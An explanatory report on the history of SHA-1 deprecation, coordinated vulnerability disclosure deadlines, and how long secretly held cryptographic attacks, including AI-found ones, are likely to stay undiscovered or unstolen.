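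The computation took about 2^63.1 steps, almost exactly what NIST had expected in 2006. It used 6,500 years of processor time and about 100 years of graphics card time, which Google spread over many machines. Stevens and colleagues estimated that renting the equipment for the second, more expensive phase would have cost $110,000 at the lowest prices, or $560,000 at the standard rate. They were lucky, because that phase would normally have required about 2.5 times as many intermediate results.

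In its press release, CWI (2017) said "industry deprecation proved to be too slow". This was fair for signed documents and software, but much less so for websites. Certificate authorities had stopped issuing ordinary SHA-1 certificates almost 14 months earlier, and Chrome had stopped accepting them a month earlier. Firefox stopped accepting them the day after the announcement, a change its developers had already planned for early 2017.

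In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017), the team promised to wait 90 days, in line with Google's usual disclosure policy, before releasing code that would let anyone turn two images into a pair of different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. It also held back the code for the attack itself. Gmail began checking files for the technique, and the team offered the public a free detection tool.

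Part of this delay achieved very little. Goregaokar (2017) noted in *Clarifying Misconceptions About SHAttered* that by 26 February, three days after the announcement, someone had put a generator of matching PDFs online. The generator's author did not need the team's code or computing power, because anyone could reuse the two published files to make new pairs. Withholding the attack code was more useful, because anyone who wanted a different kind of collision still had to repeat a very large computation.

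The published files also caused damage their creators had not foreseen. Within hours, a developer of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, added both files to the project's code repository. According to PCWorld's *SHA-1 collision can break SVN code repositories* (2017), the developer wanted to test whether the collision could harm WebKit's storage system. The repository ran on Subversion, a program that keeps every version of a project's files and uses SHA-1 to avoid storing the same file twice. When Subversion received two different files with the same fingerprint, the repository became corrupted and began giving errors.

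Deleting the files did not fully solve the problem, so WebKit's developers had to repair the repository by hand. Any other Subversion repository could have failed in the same way. Subversion's developers quickly released a script to block such files and later issued corrected versions. In the meantime, according to a message on the Git mailing list (2017), WebKit's repository was working again but still had no protection against a repeat.

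The developer had used the example that the researchers published as proof, and nobody had attacked WebKit. The team held back its software for 90 days but released the two finished files, assuming they were safe. If Subversion's developers had received the files privately beforehand, they could have had the script ready when the files were published. But the researchers would first have had to think of Subversion, which used SHA-1 to save space, not to check signatures.

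### The chosen-prefix attack, 2020

The two SHAttered files had to begin the same way. In January 2020, *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) presented the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, which allows the two files to begin differently. Researchers had used the same kind of attack against RapidSSL in 2008.

The two researchers had cut the work for such a collision from about 2^67 steps to 2^63.4, a reduction by a factor of roughly 13. They ran the computation for two months on 900 graphics cards and, unlike the SHAttered team, did not need Google's data centers. Schneier (2020), in *New SHA-1 Attack*, quotes them as paying $75,000 for a computation that would have cost $45,000 at cheaper rental prices.

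Leurent and Peyrin targeted PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email. PGP users vouch for each other by signing one another's public keys. The researchers produced two keys for different people such that a signature on the first was also valid on the second. An attacker could ask others to sign a key in the attacker's own name and then use their signatures to impersonate somebody else.

The researchers warned the developers of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, before publishing. An older version of the program still signed keys with SHA-1 by default, and the newer version accepted those signatures. In November 2019, GnuPG's developers changed the newer version to reject any SHA-1 signature made on a key after January 2019. It still accepted older signatures, which users had made before the attack was practical.

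Leurent and Peyrin also contacted several other affected organizations. Many programs other than browsers still accepted SHA-1 certificates, and two common protocols for secure connections still allowed SHA-1 signatures. The researchers could not reach everyone responsible because there was no forum for doing so outside the web.

Websites were in little danger by then. Browsers had rejected SHA-1 certificates for more than two years, and authorities had to put at least 64 random bits in each certificate's serial number, which also made forgery harder. The ban on SHA-1 came four years before its chosen-prefix collision, whereas the forged MD5 certificate came 18 months after the chosen-prefix collision for MD5.

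This comparison covers only public attacks. Nobody has reported a forged SHA-1 certificate, but the makers of Flame kept their method secret, and other attackers may have been years ahead of Leurent and Peyrin.

The later attacks also show how the authorities' forecast held up. The table sets Walker's predicted cost of an ordinary collision beside later figures.

| Walker's forecast in 2012 | Later figure |
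|---|---|
| $700,000 in 2015 | $75,000 to $120,000, estimated in 2015 |
| $173,000 in 2018 | $110,000 in 2017, for the main phase of SHAttered |
| $43,000 in 2021 | $11,000 in 2020, with Leurent and Peyrin's improvements |

Walker's forecasts were all too high, the one for 2015 by at least a factor of five. He had assumed that computing would become cheaper but the attack would stay the same. Researchers then moved the work to graphics cards and kept improving the attack. An organization that timed its migration by the forecast would have had less time than it thought.

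### Git and software signing

No browser maker set a deadline for Git, the version-control program most software developers use, to stop using SHA-1. Git identifies every file and change in a project by its SHA-1 fingerprint. Copies of a project must use the same identifiers to exchange changes, so moving to another hash function affects every tool that uses those identifiers.

The SHAttered team warned that an attacker could build two versions of a project, one harmless and one with a hidden flaw, that Git could not tell apart. This would require computing a new collision. Linus Torvalds, who created Git, wanted to move to another hash function but saw no emergency. SecurityWeek's *Apache Subversion System Affected by SHA-1 Collision* quotes Torvalds as saying there was a plan and it would take time.

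PCWorld reports that Git's developers decided to add software that detects collision attacks, which gave them time to plan the replacement of SHA-1. Torvalds argued that an attack is hardly worth paying for if Git can easily detect it. His argument is convincing as long as people install the check and it catches the attacks that matter. The check also gave Git's developers less reason to hurry.

Software signing fell between Git and the web. Microsoft could set rules for Windows, and it applied its 2016 ban on new SHA-1 certificates to software as well as websites. But in November 2016 it released updates that stopped Internet Explorer and Edge from marking some SHA-1-signed files as untrusted (Microsoft, 2016). A website owner can replace a certificate in a day, but people may keep using a signed program for years after its maker has stopped updating it or gone out of business. Rejecting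 the old signature would warn users away from software that nobody will sign again.

When it blocked SHA-1 websites in 2017, Microsoft also exempted certificates that companies issue for their own internal networks. It advised those companies to replace SHA-1 but let them decide when.

### The final date, 2030

In December 2022, NIST announced that it would end the use of SHA-1 for protecting data in all applications by 31 December 2030. At the time, its rules still allowed SHA-1 for purposes that do not depend on collision resistance. NIST said it made the change because attacks on SHA-1 were becoming more severe, and it cited Leurent and Peyrin's work.

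| Step | Date | Time since the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yin and Yu's attack becomes public | February 2005 | – |
| NIST's first deadline for ending new federal signatures | December 2010 | 5 years 10 months |
| NIST's second deadline | December 2013 | 8 years 10 months |
| Ban on new SHA-1 certificates for public websites | January 2016 | 10 years 11 months |
| Last major browsers block SHA-1 websites | May 2017 | 12 years 3 months |
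| Planned end of SHA-1 for protecting data | December 2030 | 25 years 10 months |

More than half of the total time comes after browsers finished dropping SHA-1. The remaining uses are spread across many products, and most are less exposed to collisions than certificates were, so a slower schedule is easier to defend. NIST still recommends that everyone move as soon as possible.

This time NIST has attached a consequence to the date. The US government buys only cryptographic products that have passed an official test, and after 2030 it will not buy any that still use SHA-1. NIST gave companies eight years to submit new versions and warned them not to wait, because the testing program usually has a backlog before a deadline. Like the browsers' ban, the rule penalizes companies that ignore it.

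NIST must remove SHA-1 from the standard that defines it, but said in February 2025 that it had not yet begun revising the text. In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a contributor called msirringhaus proposed that Mozilla start removing SHA-1 from its own cryptographic library early, because testing takes a long time and users' stored data depends on SHA-1. NIST expects the same difficulty elsewhere and will keep the old specification available so that people can still read and check data from before 2031.

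## Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

The researchers who forged a certificate in 2008 had to decide for themselves whom to warn and how long to wait. People who find ordinary software flaws can follow an established procedure, which gives the product's maker a limited time to fix the flaw before the public learns the details. The procedure depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw in that time, which is rarely possible when the flaw is in an algorithm.

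### From report to publication

A typical case involves a finder, who discovers the flaw, and a vendor, the company or project responsible for the product. The finder privately sends the vendor a report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The vendor confirms the flaw and develops a fix, often with the finder's help. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, recalls in its FAQ cases in which a vendor's first fix was incomplete or introduced a new flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019).

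The finder and the vendor keep the flaw secret, under an embargo, while the vendor works on a fix. The vendor then releases the fix with an advisory, which lists the affected versions and what users should do. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time or some weeks later, so that other researchers can test the fix and look for similar flaws.

A finder who cannot reach the vendor, or who must deal with many vendors at once, can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handled the RADIUS flaw in 2024, is one of the oldest. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. If they accept it, they try to contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt, unless they agree on another date with the finder.

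Two international standards cover this work, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosing flaws and ISO/IEC 30111 on handling them. They are mainly for vendors and assume that one finder reports to one vendor. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, covers flaws that affect many vendors in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). It advises vendors to find out in advance whose components they use and who builds on their products, and to set up secure channels with both groups. Vendors that share a component also need to release their fixes together, because one vendor's fix can reveal the flaw in the others' products.

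### Why finders set deadlines

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. A vendor has little reason to hurry if it believes only the finder knows about the flaw. But attackers often find the same flaws as researchers, and neither the vendor nor the finder can tell when this has happened.

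CERT/CC (2000) announced in October 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that period, on the ground that 45 days is already hard for a large organization and a shorter deadline would not speed things up. CERT/CC publishes earlier if attackers are using the flaw and later if the remedy is especially difficult. Its main example of a difficult remedy is a change to a standard.

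Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. From 2021 until November 2026, it waited another 30 days after a timely fix before publishing, so that users could install it. It could also grant 14 days' grace if a fix was nearly ready. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a fix. Since it introduced the grace period in 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14.

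These figures show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not how long they would have taken without one. Project Zero also compared vendors' behavior over time, which is better evidence of a deadline's effect. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

Even these comparisons may overstate the benefit, since other things also changed over those years. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes. It hopes that vendors will rank flaws by their impact again once more researchers set deadlines.

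### The argument for publishing at once

Some people thought even 45 days was too long and favored full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything immediately, without waiting for a fix. Supporters argue that vendors stall unless they are under public pressure, and that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for example by turning off the faulty feature. They also assume that some attackers already know about the flaw. When CERT/CC's rule was new, Government Technology quoted the security trainer Alan Paller on this objection: "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Paller added that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

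Opponents reply that attackers read the publications too, and often act on them faster than users do. In one of FIRST's examples, researchers at a January 2015 conference described a flaw involving Apache Commons Collections, a widely used code library, without telling the library's developers. That November, somebody published working attacks on several products, again without warning the vendors, who had evidently not fixed their products in the ten months since the conference.

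Full disclosure is now rare. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 4% practiced it and 92% used some form of coordinated disclosure.

A deadline is a compromise between the two positions, but Project Zero still faces the same objection whenever a vendor misses one. It replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because a modern attack usually needs several flaws and a Project Zero report typically describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. But Project Zero also observes that attackers wait for flaws that take little extra work to exploit, including design flaws.

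### Project Zero's changes in 2025 and 2026

A fix does not protect users until it reaches their devices. If a chip maker repairs its software, for example, a phone maker still has to include the repair in its own update. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial meant to shorten this delay (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Companies that build on the product would then know to expect a fix.

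Willis did not expect these notices to help attackers, because they contain no technical details and everybody already assumes that complex software has flaws. The second reason would not apply to a widely used cipher, which people choose because they believe it has no serious flaws.

Silvanovich (2026) announced a stricter policy for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix, and no longer adds time for users to install the fix. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

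AI is the reason for the change. Models find flaws quickly, so an attacker is more likely to find the same one during an embargo. Models can also help attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so Silvanovich no longer sees a benefit in keeping the details private for another 30 days. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

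Vendors warned Project Zero that cutting disclosure deadlines immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought that it would cause less serious flaws to be fixed before more serious ones, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich accepted that delaying publication still had some short-term value, and therefore phased in the shorter periods.

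AI companies are also changing their own policies. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets disclosure periods of 30 or 45 days, starting in January 2027. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan that lets software maintainers decide who learns of a vulnerability first. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written on behalf of the software company Red Hat, argues that disclosure still has to depend on people and trust rather than speed alone.

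### ROCA, 2017

In January 2017, Czech and Slovak researchers found a flaw in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, a common public-key algorithm that relies on two secret prime numbers. Software on the chips chose primes with a recognizable structure, which allowed an attacker to compute a private key from the public key alone. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that this would cost at most $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The flaw did not affect RSA itself or keys generated by other software.

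The researchers told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before going public. But Infineon's customers, who had built the chips into laptops, access cards and passports, also had to act. In its review *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) put the number of affected chips at a billion or more.

Estonia depended on identity cards more than most countries did. Its residents use them to sign documents and to log in to banks and government services. Between 750,000 and 800,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people.

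| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the report to Infineon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Researchers tell Infineon | 0 |
| 30 August | Researchers tell the Estonian authorities | 210 |
| 5 September | The card maker Gemalto confirms the flaw to Estonia | 216 |
| 16 October | Researchers publish a notice without the method | 257 |
| 25 October | Estonia releases an update for its cards | 266 |
| 30 October | Researchers publish the full paper | 271 |
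| 3 November | Estonia suspends the certificates on the affected cards | 275 |

Estonia therefore learned of the flaw seven months after Infineon did, and from the researchers rather than its supplier. According to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*, Gemalto confirmed the problem only after the Estonian police, who issue the cards, asked about it. The police later sued Gemalto for failing to pass on the warning, a failure the company's representatives denied. In its review, RIA concluded that international warning systems had also failed, because they were designed for incidents that had already caused harm. CERT/CC's records show that it notified the technology company Atos even later, on 24 October, eight days after the public notice.

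The Estonians had an update ready just eight weeks after the researchers' warning. It switched the cards to elliptic curves, a different kind of public-key cryptography that did not have the flaw. The chips already supported it, so the cards did not have to be replaced. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* reports that choosing this solution took little time because there were few alternatives. Most of the work went into developing and testing the software, adapting the remote update system, and preparing banks and other services to accept the new keys.

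Cardholders could install it at home or at a police service point. When the government suspended the old certificates, the prime minister said that nobody was known to have misused a card but that the threat had become real, according to ID.ee, the cards' official website. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that people had renewed about 327,000 cards by 8 December, a little over a month later. The remaining cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to renew.

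Estonia benefited from cryptographic agility because its ID cards supported a second algorithm and could be updated remotely. Other countries with the same chips had to revoke the certificates on their cards outright.

The researchers' notice of 16 October included a tool for checking whether a key was weak, but they withheld the method for another two weeks. This gave defenders little extra time. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, describe how they rebuilt the attack from the limited notice. They are two of the world's leading cryptographers, so most criminals would have needed longer. But the long embargo before the notice had given defenders far more time than withholding the method did, at least those who had been told about the flaw.

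### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in most modern processors, could let one program read another's secrets. Chip makers could not change the processors they had already sold, so operating-system developers and cloud companies had to work around the flaws in software. Many organizations therefore needed to know about the flaws before the public did.

Google Project Zero reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. It granted an extension, one of only ten it lists among 2,103 cases, which brought the total time before disclosure to 216 days. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making unusual and urgent changes to the system. After press reports about a serious processor flaw, the companies published on 3 January, six days early.

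The embargo had included large technology companies but left out many others that needed to respond. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the news broke. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, also learned about the flaws when the public did and had to start work when attackers could already read about them.

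Keeping people out of an embargo does not reliably protect the secret, but including them is also risky. CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* warns that a leak becomes more likely as an embargo gets longer or includes more parties. A working-group draft from NTIA (2015), a US government agency, treated a silent leak as worse than a public one, because the embargo's members still believe the secret is safe while attackers may have it. The draft also described pressure on quick vendors to wait for the slowest, since vendors that protected their own users early might be excluded from the next embargo.

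### When the flaw is in an algorithm

ROCA and Spectre were difficult cases for coordinated disclosure, but the finders at least knew which manufacturers to tell. An algorithm such as RSA or AES has no manufacturer, and nobody has a list of all the organizations that use it. The finder can inform standards bodies, browser makers and library maintainers, but none of them can install a replacement for everyone.

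The usual rules about whom to tell don't help much either. By default, Project Zero tells only the vendor that has to write the fix, because sharing its findings with other affected organizations risks leaks and delays. An algorithm has no such vendor. CERT/CC is willing to inform anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, along with operators of critical infrastructure at risk. For a widely used algorithm, that group would be far larger than the one that failed to keep Spectre secret.

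Deadlines also lose much of their purpose when the flaw is in an algorithm. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor because the vendor can avoid embarrassment by releasing a fix in time, but no single organization can release a fix for an algorithm. A deadline is acceptable only if missing it does limited harm, and Project Zero's reasons for expecting limited harm do not apply here. An attacker may not need to combine a broken algorithm with other flaws. With ROCA, an attacker needed only the public key and some computing time.

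The web took about three and a half years to replace SHA-1 after Microsoft set its dates. That is 14 times Project Zero's current deadline and more than 40 times the one planned for 2028. If a finder published a practical attack after 90 days, attackers would have years to use it against systems that had not yet changed.

Existing disclosure policies recognize that some flaws take longer to fix than their standard deadlines allow. CERT/CC extends its schedule for changes to standards, and Anthropic accepts that flaws requiring a new specification cannot always be fixed in 30 or 45 days. Project Zero still makes rare exceptions for hardware. None of them sets a maximum time for such cases, so a company that finds an attack on a widely used algorithm has to negotiate a date or choose one itself.

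Having no deadline is also dangerous. One of FIRST's examples concerns DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. In 1999, the developer of one DNS program added a defense against a weakness in the protocol, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists. Other vendors knew about the defense, but nothing forced them to adopt it, and many didn't add it until 2008, when a researcher demonstrated a practical attack.

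Finders and standards bodies can still set deadlines for other steps. With SHA-1, the browser makers set a date to stop accepting old certificates that did not depend on when researchers would publish an attack. FIRST also describes a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure, in which the finder or vendor names the affected product, the worst possible damage and the date of the next announcement, but gives no hint of how the attack works. Vendors often use it when too many parties are involved to keep a secret. In April 2016, for example, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, gave five days' notice of an important security update. That was enough time to prepare to install a patch, but people who have to replace an algorithm would need years of warning.

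## How long a secret discovery stays secret

A company that withholds an attack needs the secret to last until defenders have replaced the algorithm. Before then, someone else may rediscover the attack, steal it, or work it out from clues, including the company's own warning. Researchers have measured how often people rediscover flaws in software, but nobody has done the same for algorithms, where the best evidence comes from a few historical cases.

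### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that Triple DES applies three times. The US government adopted DES in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team already knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. In this attack, the attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and works out the key by comparing the results. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the team kept its reasons for the design secret. The technique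 worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if the team had explained the design.

Outsiders took until about 1990 to catch up. In 1988, den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The following year, the cryptographer Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened DES with 8 of its 16 rounds, but did not reveal the method. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on FEAL. Biham and Shamir then reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they had broken the eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC.

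To break the full cipher this way, an attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 2^47 chosen messages, or more than a thousand terabytes of data, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

The technique therefore stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. Another government could still have found it and also kept it secret.

This secret was also unusually easy to justify. IBM had protected DES against the attack before anyone used the cipher, so DES users lost little by not knowing about it, although the silence led many people to suspect a hidden weakness. FEAL's designers had no published account of the attack to learn from, and their cipher proved vulnerable to it. A company that finds an attack on an algorithm already in use is in a worse position than IBM, because users remain exposed for as long as the attack stays secret and they keep using the algorithm.

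### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery in ordinary software and arrived at different rates.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained records that outsiders rarely see, covering more than 200 zero-day exploits. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw for which nobody has yet released a fix. The exploits came from a private group that had also supplied exploits to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*.

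Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws other people had found and made public between 2002 and 2016. Others exposed under 1% of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software developers' records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. Among the three larger products, it ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

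OpenSSL had a much lower rate of duplicate discoveries, with only 2 among 57 flaws, but its records were incomplete. For example, a serious flaw called Heartbleed went unnoticed for years before two teams independently found it within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The first version of the study, from July 2017, gave a higher rate of 15% to 20% a year, as Naked Security reported. Herr and colleagues corrected it that October, after learning that some of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also removed a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of flaws the NSA kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. No public research shows what kinds of flaws intelligence agencies keep, so there was no good basis for applying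 the rate to those flaws.

The two studies disagree mainly because they looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's group wanted flaws that would be useful for breaking into computers, and it may have used different methods and searched in different places than people who report flaws to developers do. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people examine at once, often because the developer pays for reports. They also note that RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 exploits, or nine a year.

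Both studies miss people who find a flaw and keep quiet, as the makers of Flame did with their attack on MD5. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about hostile agencies finding them in secret. Herr and colleagues could track a flaw only until its developer released a fix, because people have little reason to report it again after that. A flaw kept secret goes unfixed, so others have longer to find it.

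Neither study covers flaws in the mathematics of an algorithm. Developers constantly change their programs and add new mistakes, many of which automatic testing finds. An established algorithm stays the same for decades, so any serious flaw that remains must have escaped the experts who studied it. This suggests that people working with the same methods will not find it quickly. But an AI model may search differently, so decades of human failure are weak evidence of how long another model would need.

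### From a yearly rate to the chance of keeping a secret

If a secret has a chance r of ending in any given year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − r)^t. It has to survive every year in turn, so its yearly chances of surviving are multiplied together. The table applies this formula to the measured rates and to a hypothetical rate of 50%.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Lasts 1 year | 3.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
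|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 81% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all products) | 87% | 62% | 51% | 26% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 78% | 42% | 29% | 8% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |

The web needed about three and a half years to replace SHA-1 after Microsoft set its dates. At the rates in the two studies, a secret would have a 42% to 81% chance of lasting that long. Moody and colleagues estimated that a new cryptographic standard takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use. Even at the lowest rate, a secret would have only slightly better than an even chance of lasting ten years.

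The odds are worse for a company with several secrets. If it holds three, and each has a 75% chance of lasting five years, the chance that all three last is about 42%, assuming that finding one does not help anyone find the others.

The formula also assumes the same risk every year, which does not match the data. At 5.7% a year, fewer than a tenth of RAND's exploits would have become public within a year and a half, but about a quarter did. Another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The group itself may have disclosed some of the flaws that became public early. Herr and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chrome and Android, where more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

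The likely explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. People find the easy ones soon, and the rest can last for many years. A company with a new secret can't tell which kind it has, so it should not count on an average lifetime such as the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart calculated for RAND's exploits.

### When rivals are a few months behind

Past rates of rediscovery are a poor guide to how long an attack will stay secret when a new tool made it possible to find. Other people may have little chance of finding the attack until they get a similar tool, and a much better chance afterwards. How long an attack found by an AI model stays secret therefore depends partly on how soon others have a comparable model.

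Most public estimates concern open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model without its developer watching. Raschka (2026) wrote *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* after that week's announcements about cryptography. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on a common index.

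On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Several major open-weight models since 2024 had been roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap may be wider in computer security, where Epoch AI's estimate is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in computer security, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models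 on Cyber?*).

Some of these figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not. None of the estimates measures skill at finding new attacks on cryptography, which may depend on abilities that general tests barely cover.

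They are also measured from the date a proprietary model becomes public. A lab can use a model internally for months before that, which gives it a longer lead. If a lab finds an attack three months before releasing the model, and open-weight models catch up four months after the release, outsiders will have a comparable model seven months after the discovery. Other companies with unreleased models may have one sooner.

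A rival with a comparable model may still not find the attack, because somebody has to choose the right algorithm, pay for the computation and recognize a correct result. But rivals catch up quickly compared with the time a migration takes. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is 5% in the first six months, while rivals catch up, and 50% in each of the next three years. The secret would then have about a 12% chance of lasting three and a half years, compared with 62% at the overall rate that Herr and colleagues measured. Nobody knows the true rates, but the example shows how much depends on what happens after rivals catch up.

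The best evidence of fast rediscovery would be two labs finding the same attack. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months. They did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, and they withheld the exact dates of discovery. If the weaknesses were the same, the second lab found them within months of the first, and a third could soon find them too.

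If the labs found different weaknesses, the case for secrecy is not much stronger. Widely used cryptography would then have more flaws than one lab has found, so an attacker could find a different flaw from the one kept secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that low rediscovery rates in software may similarly mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case fixing one gives users only modest protection. Replacing an algorithm is more effective because it removes all of the algorithm's flaws at once, including those nobody has found.

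### Theft and lab security

A discovery can also stop being secret because someone steals it from the finder. Herr and colleagues give the example of the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools taken from the NSA. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, relied on one of the flaws they exposed. An AI company can't assume that it will protect its secrets better than the NSA did.

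A mathematical method is also harder to guard than an AI model. The weights of a leading model are very large files, and a company can limit and monitor large transfers. But the idea behind an attack may fit on a few pages, and an employee could explain it in a conversation.

Two incidents in October 2026 show how outsiders or employees might get at such information. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents from Cathedral, a security startup, got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

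Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen some internal data but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed accepted research standards.

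Anthropic's reply is reassuring about its models but less so about its discoveries, because staff may discuss an important result in meetings and chat messages long before they write it up. There is no public sign that Cathedral saw anything about cryptography, and Anthropic may have kept such work in separate systems.

In the other incident, TechSpot reported that the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Whatever the outcome of the case, a recording from such a room could reveal what a company has found and what it plans to do about it, even if its computers and models are secure.

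In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their cryptographic findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both measures are necessary because a thief who takes a model can use it to look for the attack again. They reduce the risk of theft but can't show that no theft has already happened. A company that doesn't notice a theft may keep the attack secret to give defenders time to prepare, even though the thief may already have it.

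### What a warning gives away

A company that announces it has found an attack helps others find it, even if the method stays secret. Looking for an attack on a well-studied algorithm is normally a gamble. Suppose a search costs $10 million and a successful attack would be worth $200 million to a government. If the chance of success is 2%, the search is worth only $4 million on average, and the government has no reason to pay for it. If an announcement raises the chance to 50%, the same search is worth $100 million on average. Searchers are also less likely to give up after a failure, because they know there is something to find.

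Researchers use such hints in ordinary software too. Herr and colleagues note that two Google researchers, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, published a series of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner in 2017. Anyone following their work could guess that the scanner contained more. Differential cryptanalysis may be a similar case. Murphy published the method only about a year after Shamir demonstrated its effect in a talk, but Coppersmith does not say whether the talk helped Murphy, and den Boer had already published some of the ideas.

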